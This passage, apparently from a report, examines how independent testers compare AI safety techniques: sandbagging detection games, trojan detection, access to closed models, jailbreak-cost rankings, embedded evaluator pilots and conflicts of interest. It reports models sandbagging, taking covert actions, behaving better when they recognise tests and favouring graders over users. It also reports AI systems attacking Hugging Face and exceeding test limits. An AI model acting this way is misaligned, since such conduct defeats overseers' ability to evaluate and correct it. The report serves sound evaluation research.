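| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
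| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It initially advised deploying only Cedar. With so few models, the count is weak evidence, since coin flips would give two or fewer correct answers half the time. The reasons for the mistakes are more informative.

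Reading the answers failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a real weak model. Prompting failed because it often improved the honest models as much as the sandbaggers. Probes did better and correctly pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

Retraining was the most effective method. The researchers trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's scores jumped on the tests where it had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later check found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

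The same check shows why a rising score is imperfect evidence of sandbagging. Oak's password unlocked only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was presumably new learning. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend retraining more for removing possible sandbagging before a test than for detecting it. They tried several methods, including sparse autoencoders, only after they knew the answers, so promising results from those methods don't show that the blue team could have won.

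### Planted flaws and natural ones

Testers can score a detector if they know which flaws were planted. If a detector flags a commercial model for sandbagging, nobody can check whether it is right. In the auditing game, the password proved that Cedar had the ability it was hiding. NIST knew which models had trojans, and Chanin knew the true features, so testers could count misses and false alarms.

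Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that flaws which arise by themselves may differ from planted ones, and that this could make them easier or harder to deal with. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might write out the plan in its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar. It might also resist retraining, whereas a password lock may come off easily. In that case, the game would overstate how well the winning method works.

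The way researchers plant a flaw can change which methods work. In a practice round, the red team made two simpler sandbaggers by training them on the answers of a model told to underperform. The blue team caught one by reading its answers and raised no false alarms. The same approach failed completely on Cedar. Results on artificial data can also depend on the setup. When Chanin varied the artificial model, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

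TrojAI had the opposite problem, because some supposedly clean models had flaws that nobody had planted. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. A detector that finds one has discovered a real weakness, even if the answer key lists the model as clean.

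Testers can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by planting the same flaw in several ways and trusting a ranking only if it holds across them. Five models and one blue team were too few for this check.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of these comparisons used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest public systems are far more capable, and the evidence on whether results carry over to them is mixed.

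The weakness that Hossain and colleagues found seems to persist in larger models. They ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models without added defenses. After harmful retraining, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. This is decent evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show how well the seven defenses would work on larger models.

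In the steering comparison, prompting led on both sizes of Gemma, but by a much wider margin on the larger one. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while ReFT-r1's score fell from 0.57 to 0.52 and the score for sparse autoencoders barely changed. Testing only the smaller model would have made ReFT-r1 look fairly close to prompting.

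Some methods have an advantage only at certain model sizes. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka's lead in removing spurious correlations on Gemma did not appear on Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters. They suspect that Pythia had not learned the relevant concepts well enough, though Chanin's audit suggests that the measure may partly explain the result. In TrojAI, weight analysis became less effective as models grew.

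The data filtering result would matter most for frontier models, but it is among the hardest to extend to them. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related science, or make better use of documents it finds online. EleutherAI stopped training its models soon after the unfiltered one could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions, and never trained them to act as chatbots. In AISI's later work on protein models, the effects of filtering did not always survive further training.

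Larger tests are often too expensive, even though capable open models are available. Hossain and colleagues put these only several months behind closed models. Their main experiment called for as many as 7,560 attack runs (21 models, nine attacks and 40 settings), which would be very expensive on a model a hundred times the size. Testing data filtering at the frontier would mean training a leading model twice, once with the dangerous documents and once without, and few organizations other than the developers could pay for that. By August 2025, some developers had said that they filter their training data, but EleutherAI found none that had explained how it checked the effect.

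## Access to closed models and their safeguards

The developer of a closed model decides which versions outsiders may use, and so largely determines which techniques they can compare. With an open model, testers can remove a safeguard or replace it with a competing one themselves.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the tester can use | Comparisons it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | The finished system with every safeguard on | One company's whole set of safeguards against another's |
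| Filters off | The same model without the filters around it | The developer's filters against none, or against an outside filter on the same model |
| No safety training | A version that follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones | Safety training against none, and, if the filters can be switched on and off, each layer alone and both together |
| Weights or internals | The model's parameters, or its internal activity as it works | Different training methods on one model, and tools that read or adjust internal activity |
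| Training records | Versions saved during training, training data and logs | The model before and after each safety step the developer took |

Developers call a model without safety training "helpful-only". Evaluators usually want one to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version that also lacks runtime protections. A tester can measure dangerous capabilities with that version alone, but to compare safeguards they also need the protected versions and have to attack them all with equal effort.

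METR (2026) had some of this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with some guardrails removed) and the raw chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR used this access to measure the model's ability on software tasks. It could instead have run the same attacks on both versions to measure how much the missing guardrails contribute.

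Each kind of access in the table does not necessarily include the ones listed before it. A developer can show someone its training records on its own premises without releasing the weights, and the weights alone don't reveal how the developer produced them. Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, but this doesn't restore the model as it was before safety training.

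Training records are useful because they cover techniques that the developer has already applied at full scale. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals), proposes that outsiders routinely carry out "training-run assessments". The assessors would examine saved versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. If the developer changed its training after noticing deception, for example, the assessors could compare versions saved before and after the change to see whether deception became rarer. But developers often change several things at once, and only another training run could show what a different method would have done.

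What testers find also depends on how much time and information they have. A tester who has a filter-free model for two days may miss a weakness that they would find in two months, or immediately with the developer's documentation. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

A lack of time or access can leave an outside evaluation incomplete, as happened with GPT-5.5. After AISI found a jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, OpenAI changed them. OpenAI says its own outside testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test that version. AISI therefore had no result of its own from after the fix and could not measure how much it helped.

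### An ablation with four versions

An invented example shows what each kind of access adds. A developer protects a model with safety training and a filter, and a tester attacks four versions of the model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeed.

| | No filter | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety training | 40% | 8% |
| With safety training | 10% | 2% |

An outsider with access only to the public product can see that 2 percent of attacks succeed, but cannot tell how much the training and the filter each contribute. The same figure could come from a product with excellent training and a poor filter, where 3 percent of attacks succeed against the training alone and 30 percent against the filter alone. The way a request fails may hint at which layer stopped it, since a filter often returns a standard error message while a trained model refuses in its own words. But the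 outsider still cannot tell whether the other layer would have stopped the attack too.

With the filter off, the tester also sees the 10 percent of attacks that get past the training, and learns that the filter stops four in five of them. The tester could then put another company's filter around the same model and compare the two filters directly, but would still not know how much the training contributes.

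All four numbers are needed to work out what each layer does, and even then its contribution depends on what else is in place:

- The filter removes 32 points by itself (40 − 8) but only 8 points when the model already has safety training (10 − 2).
- The training removes 30 points by itself (40 − 10) but only 6 points when the filter is already on (8 − 2).

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages each layer's effect on its own and its effect when added to the other layer. This gives the filter 20 points and the training 18, which add up to the full drop of 38. The average is useful for reporting the result, but a company deciding whether it can remove the filter needs to know the 8 points that the filter adds to the training, because its model already has the training.

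The four numbers also show whether the layers have the same weaknesses. Training lets through a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the filter lets through a fifth. If the two fail independently, the combined rate should be

40% × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2%

which matches the table. If every attack that beat the filter also beat the training, the combined rate would be 8 percent, and the training would add nothing to a filtered model. A developer might therefore do better with a slightly weaker filter that fails on different attacks. Nobody can discover this by testing the finished product.

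Small differences between layers would still be hard to establish. With 1,000 separate attacks on each version, the margin of error on the gap between 8 and 10 percent is about 2.5 points, so the tester could not tell whether the filter or the training works better on its own. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,600 attacks per version.

### Ranking finished products

FAR.AI's July 2026 AI Security Leaderboard ranks four models by the cost of breaking them, and it shows how much a tester can learn without any of this access. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to send the models several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

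*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 was the weakest model, costing $58 to break across all domains and $24 in cyber alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for under $300. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak below $14,000.

A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident of scoring. However, the $14,000 is a lower limit, so it does not show which of the two strongest models is harder to break. The cutoff for a universal attack also excludes some attacks that would be useful to a criminal, such as one that worked on 70 percent of harmful requests.

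FAR.AI describes several other limits. Its headline costs are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. It tested a representative set of attacks, not every known one, and deliberately held some back. The costs measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, so they are not market prices. Surviving the tests does not certify a model as secure.

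FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it suggests for government purchases, lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI intends the standard as a minimum, so passing proves fairly little, but failing means a model is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop. FAR.AI plans to make it stricter as attacks and defenses change.

The standard is more useful than the ranking to a developer with weak safeguards, because it shows which kinds of attack need attention and that someone has solved each of them. But it doesn't specify how to stop them, so one company could pass by training its model to resist a given attack and another by using a filter. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses.

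### A test with before-and-after versions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, is the clearest test so far of a safety technique on a closed model. The researchers had the access that the Leaderboard lacked, and compared OpenAI models before and after training meant to prevent scheming. The training used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model a set of written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. In this study, the principles forbade covert action and strategic deception.

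Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations, chosen to be unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini. The training also worked on models that the researchers had first given hidden goals, although further attacks on those models still produced some misbehavior.

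Comparing the same model with and without deliberative alignment training isolates the effect of the training much better than comparing two products could. However, the study did not compare deliberative alignment with other ways of reducing scheming, so it does not show that the method works better than any of them. It was also not a fully third-party test, because OpenAI invented the method and its staff helped write the paper.

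A bigger difficulty is that the models often recognized the tests, and sometimes wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably checking their alignment. The researchers found experimental evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, and that a lack of it made them more common, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

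A simple model shows how misleading this could be. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognizes, and suppose that it never misbehaves when it recognizes one. If it takes covert action in a share *c* of the other cases, then

observed rate = c × (1 − r)

If *c* stayed at 20 percent while training raised *r* from 35 to 98 percent, the observed rate would fall from 13 to 0.4 percent, as it did for o3, without any change in how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Nothing in the study suggests the actual explanation is this extreme, but readers cannot distinguish this case from a real improvement using the two headline rates alone.

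The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the models' reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to ordinary users in full. Reading the reasoning may not be enough in future, since a model could recognize a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites test recognition as a reason to give evaluators access to models' internals. It also notes that the EU Code requires developers to minimize the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging.

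In later work, the same two organizations used model versions from different points in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as reinforcement learning continued, models increasingly favored satisfying the grader over doing what users had asked. A tester with only the finished model could not have observed this trend.

### The embedded pilots at OpenAI

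An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to internal systems or records. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, have tested OpenAI's models before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for reading a model's internal activity.

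| Assessor | Subject | Announced scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire's own platform, with findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers and some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including saved versions and monitoring records |
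| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only |

Apollo's task is to check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo would receive for the first stage, which includes selected released and unreleased models, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

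Some of this could support comparisons of techniques. Records of training interventions might show whether a particular change reduced deception, and METR could count how often a monitor missed misbehavior. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of monitors. But none of the four assessors has announced that it aims to find out which technique works best. Goodfire could not be a third party in a comparison that included its own tools, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

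Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

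Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results on internal-only models. The complete version will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes about access. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

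These terms give testers more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. They would still cause problems for a comparison of techniques. If OpenAI let a tester write that a new monitor beat an old one but redacted the detection rates, nobody else could judge whether the improvement justified the cost. The restriction on internal-only models also excludes any new technique that OpenAI has not yet used in a released model.

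### What OpenAI had pledged

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Both pledges followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published later that month, welcomed the commitments but warned that they might have little effect if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

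The pilots give assessors less access than an employee has. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

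Conversations with a developer's staff matter because outsiders don't know which records to request. For example, a tester studying a filter might never ask about an abandoned version that worked better, but an engineer who built that version could quickly mention it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Her description can be accurate even though the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks they plausibly satisfy a separate commitment that OpenAI made under a White House accord, but not the pledge.

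Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for two outside evaluators, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He is well informed but not neutral, as OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees.

By early December, the dispute had moved from the pledge to the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended and objected to Apollo speaking publicly while talks continued. Nightingale's researchers sided with Apollo and judged the access too narrow to test the claims it was meant to check.

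Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI may have planned to start small and widen the access later. That would be reasonable for a pilot, but it fits poorly with the announcement, in which OpenAI promised several models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behavior for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo has received less than OpenAI announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Both sides were still negotiating on December 5.

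### The case for deeper access

To credit a result to a technique, evaluators need versions of the model with and without it, as the four-version example shows. Those who want to judge a developer's overall safety have further reasons to ask for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model shortly before release miss important risks. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

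Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. This is strong evidence that outsiders need to examine earlier stages, but weaker evidence that they need to see everything an employee can, because a tester with only the relevant logs and monitoring records might have found the problem.

The early stages matter most for comparing techniques when the safeguard operates at those stages. For example, a monitor that watches AI agents at work inside the company is never part of the public product, so a tester needs access inside the company to compare it with another monitor.

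### Security and confidentiality

Developers have good reason to be careful with unprotected models. Some cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure its abilities. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the combination of the test settings, the controls around them and the models' growing capabilities. A helpful-only version would also be valuable to a thief, and each additional organization with access could leak it.

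But developers can lose control of models too, as OpenAI did when its own systems attacked Hugging Face. The August incidents therefore support strict containment wherever a test takes place more than they support keeping outsiders away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks, and examines how to give them secure access to those internals. In Transluce's pilot, its staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

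Confidentiality is harder to settle because training data and methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a filter's weaknesses can help attackers. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors therefore include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. There is much less reason to withhold the four percentages in an ablation. They might embarrass a developer whose filter does very little, but attackers couldn't use them to get past it.

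A basic ablation also requires little access. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let a tester send requests to four versions of the model. If even that seemed too risky, the tester could supply a list of attacks, and the developer could run them and return only the scored results. Outsiders would then never handle an unprotected model or see its harmful answers, but they would have to trust the developer to run the right versions, score the answers fairly and report everything. They also depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

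Comparing training methods on frontier models would also require the developer's staff, data and computers. A practical compromise might be to apply two methods to copies of the same partly trained model, which would cost far less than two full training runs. An outside group could choose the tests and withhold them until both copies were finished.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. As the levels rise, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in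 general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusions and do not guarantee that the auditor made any particular comparison. An auditor could continuously verify that a company uses the filter it claims, yet never test the model without that filter. Conversely, a tester could complete the four-version ablation in a few weeks, within an AAL-1 audit, if the developer was honest about the versions it supplied.

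A higher level matters when a developer would profit from misleading the tester. Suppose a regulator required proof that a filter removes at least 80 percent of successful attacks. A developer could make its filter look better by supplying an unusually weak version as the unfiltered model. In the invented example, the filter cuts successful attacks on the trained model from 10 to 2 percent, which just meets the requirement. If the true drop were only from 4 to 2 percent, the filter would remove half of the successful attacks and fail, but a weakened model that let through 10 percent would hide this. The auditor would therefore have to confirm that the unfiltered version was the same model that customers use, for example by inspecting the developer's servers or comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights.

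Time-limited audits also go out of date. Developers can change a filter or its threshold after release without changing the model's name, so results from an ablation in June may not apply to the product customers use in December. Continuous verification would catch such a change, but so would having the developer report every change and let the tester rerun the same attacks, which would be much cheaper.

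## Funding and conflicts of interest

Outside testers need money and access. The people who supply either may have an interest in the result, and so may the testers.

### Where the money comes from

The best overview of the funding is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of the evaluations that developers cite when they release a model. It traced each of the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. Outside groups ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card, and the same few groups appear in several developers' cards. Some of these groups receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

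The rest of the outside groups' money comes mainly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Because some overlap is expected when there are few funders and few testers, the researchers compared the funding pattern with what chance alone would produce. They found the actual funding significantly more concentrated. A tester that loses one of these funders may have few others to ask.

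The study counts evaluations of models, so it would include a comparison of safety techniques only if a developer had cited that comparison in a system card. The study also covers only funding that testers and funders disclose.

Nobody appears to have made a similar count for comparisons of techniques, so readers have to rely on the testers' own disclosures. AISI gave BELLS-O a grant, and Waibl and colleagues state that none of them sells filters. A public body produced GuardBench. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, whose own filters were in the test.

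Some groups that test safeguards or monitors disclose more about what they accept from developers. The table draws on METR's description of its funding, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, and Transluce's announcement of its pilot at OpenAI.

| Tester | What it takes from developers | Limits it states |
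| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | No money, but a significant amount of free model use | No donations from employees of frontier AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Fees, generally at the market rate | No pay that depends on the result, and no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| FAR.AI | Consulting fees | "Strict independence safeguards" |
| Transluce, for the OpenAI pilot | No money, but computing power, devices and a workspace | Editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

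These groups disagree about whether taking fees is a weakness. FAR.AI charges developers to avoid subsidizing private companies. This is fair, because a charity that tests a rich company's product for free spends donors' money on work the company could easily afford. Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as they do in older industries. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and keep its work accurate. The conflict of interest depends largely on how many clients a tester has. Losing one fee matters little to a tester with 20 clients, but a tester whose largest client covers half the salaries would have a strong reason to keep that client happy.

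### A reason to favor one result

A conflict of interest is a standing reason to favor one result over another. A tester who owns shares in a filter company has a conflict when ranking filters, even if every number the tester publishes is correct. A conflict doesn't prove bias, but knowing about it helps readers decide what to check, such as which competitors the tester included, how much effort went into tuning them, and which measure the ranking is based on.

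*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research finding that conflicts of interest in financial auditing systematically shifted findings in management's favor. Its best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it, and overlooked signs of fraud. The evidence of such bias in comparisons of safety techniques so far consists of individual cases.

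Comparisons also create more openings for conflict than tests of a single model do. Someone who tests one model has to worry mainly about ties to its developer, but BELLS-O ranks systems from 17 developers. Suppose that a tester has a 5 percent chance of some tie to any given developer, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one tie is then

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%

A rule that disqualified anyone with a tie to any entrant would exclude more than half of the possible testers. A more practical rule would depend on the kind of tie and how strongly it could affect the ranking.

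### Ranking one's own product

The AI Guardrails Index has the clearest conflict of interest. Guardrails AI, which sells filters, launched it in February 2025 to help companies choose among more than 20 products. The Index covers six categories: jailbreaks, personal data, harmful content, hallucinations, forbidden topics and mentions of competitors. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) calls the company a top performer across multiple benchmarks. On the Index's page about jailbreaks, the company names its own filter the best of all those it tested.

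Which hallucination detector ranks first depends on the measure used. Guardrails AI lists its own detector first with a score of 0.766, ahead of Bespoke Labs' Minicheck with 0.752, but Minicheck was about six times as fast. The launch post advises companies to prioritize speed in interactive products such as chatbots, and uses as its example a category in which Guardrails AI's own product was much faster than those of larger companies. A company that followed this advice when choosing a hallucination detector for a chatbot would probably pick Minicheck.

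Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* reports that the company has released its data and code. A competitor can use these to check the scores, but not to find out whether the company ran other tests and left them out. Suppose that two filters are equally good and that chance decides which one does better on each dataset. A seller who tries five datasets has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of winning on at least one, and could publish only that result, with every number correct. Nothing suggests that Guardrails AI did this, but a buyer cannot rule it out.

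A seller has less influence over a ranking that someone else runs. IBM Research chose to advertise its filters' results on GuardBench, but the Joint Research Centre had chosen the datasets and the measure.

### Building both the defense and the test

Gray Swan AI sells protection for AI systems and runs public contests with cash prizes for breaking them. Carnegie Mellon University researchers Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou founded the company. All three helped write the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, a leading automated jailbreak attack, and the 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers as a defense. The circuit-breaker paper tested the defense on HarmBench, a leading benchmark that Zou also helped create, and the defense scored well.

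This overlap is common among academics and has an innocent explanation, since few people know enough to do any of the three well. Publishing GCG also made it harder for any defense to succeed, including the founders' own. The more likely problem is that people who design a defense with certain attacks in mind tend to test it against those attacks and may not think of others.

EleutherAI and AISI later compared circuit breakers with their own method, data filtering, and found that retraining quickly undid circuit breakers, which had not been designed mainly to resist it. Each team found its own method strong against the threat it had focused on. Both findings may be correct, but neither shows which method a developer should choose.

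Gray Swan also has a commercial interest that a purely academic group lacks. It sells protection for AI models, so any result that shows models are easy to break helps its sales, even when the contest is between other companies' models. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates a separate possible conflict of interest when a ranking includes OpenAI's models.

### Selling a tool in the tested category

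Testers can have a commercial interest in a result even when their own product isn't in the test. Apollo Research sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. If Apollo concluded from its pilot at OpenAI that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, that finding could also help it sell Watcher.

Selling Watcher gives Apollo Research a reason to be harsh on OpenAI's monitors, whereas its fees and its need for future access give it reasons to be lenient. These pressures don't reliably cancel out, since they may affect different parts of a report. Apollo's four published conflict rules deal with payments from the companies it evaluates, staff who have a financial interest in those companies, and work that would misrepresent its research, but none mentions products that Apollo sells. Excluding individual staff would not solve this problem, because the whole organization benefits from the sales. Apollo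 could still assess OpenAI's monitors and leave any comparison that includes Watcher to someone else.

Transluce has a milder version of the same conflict. It offers Docent, a tool for analyzing how AI agents behave, and wrote in a fundraising appeal that developers had used its systems to help align models such as Claude 4. If Transluce evaluated Claude 4, it would partly be judging the results of its own tools. Transluce is a nonprofit, so no shareholders would gain from a good result, but one would still help its reputation and fundraising.

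### Needing to be invited back

A tester that takes no money from developers can still depend on their goodwill. METR was unusually frank about this after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies showed METR their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored these models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

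METR explains in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot. METR allowed any company to withdraw without the public finding out. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to the main conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

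METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions probably did little damage to a report on the industry's overall risk. The companies had no right to approve that report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a technique benchmark is meant to compare techniques, so a report on four companies' monitors that did not reveal which worked best would be of little use to a fifth company choosing one. Testers who need future access may therefore be more likely to avoid comparisons than to publish distorted ones.

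According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe a developer's models without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for evaluators. The risk is much smaller for techniques that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because the developer can't take back downloaded copies over a bad score.

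### Shared staff, funders and outlook

Some critics object to the whole community of evaluators more than to any particular contract. Much of the money for AI safety research comes from donors influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. People often move between AI companies, these donors' foundations and the evaluators.

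In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, among others, for links to the companies and to effective altruism. For example, a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

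Two months later, Bak-Coleman (2026) made the criticism more systematically in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapping the ties of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organizations that Transluce founded and chairs. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with such ties, and applies a test that METR staff must use under their own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the full details of a potential conflict were published.

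Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed a result. Bak-Coleman partly acknowledges this, since the essay focuses more on structure and public trust than on individual behavior. METR's ties are also more varied than the essay's summary suggests. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, as well as Longview Philanthropy, which Bak-Coleman counts among the effective altruist funders.

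It is hard to predict which way these ties would bias a tester. Friendships at AI companies might make a tester lenient, but a strong belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might lead the tester to expect safeguards to fail. When testers compare techniques, their outlook probably matters most in choosing which harms to test. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons might rank filters by how well they stop requests about pathogens, and give little weight to scams or privacy. This is less of a problem for BELLS-O because it reports results separately for 11 categories of harm.

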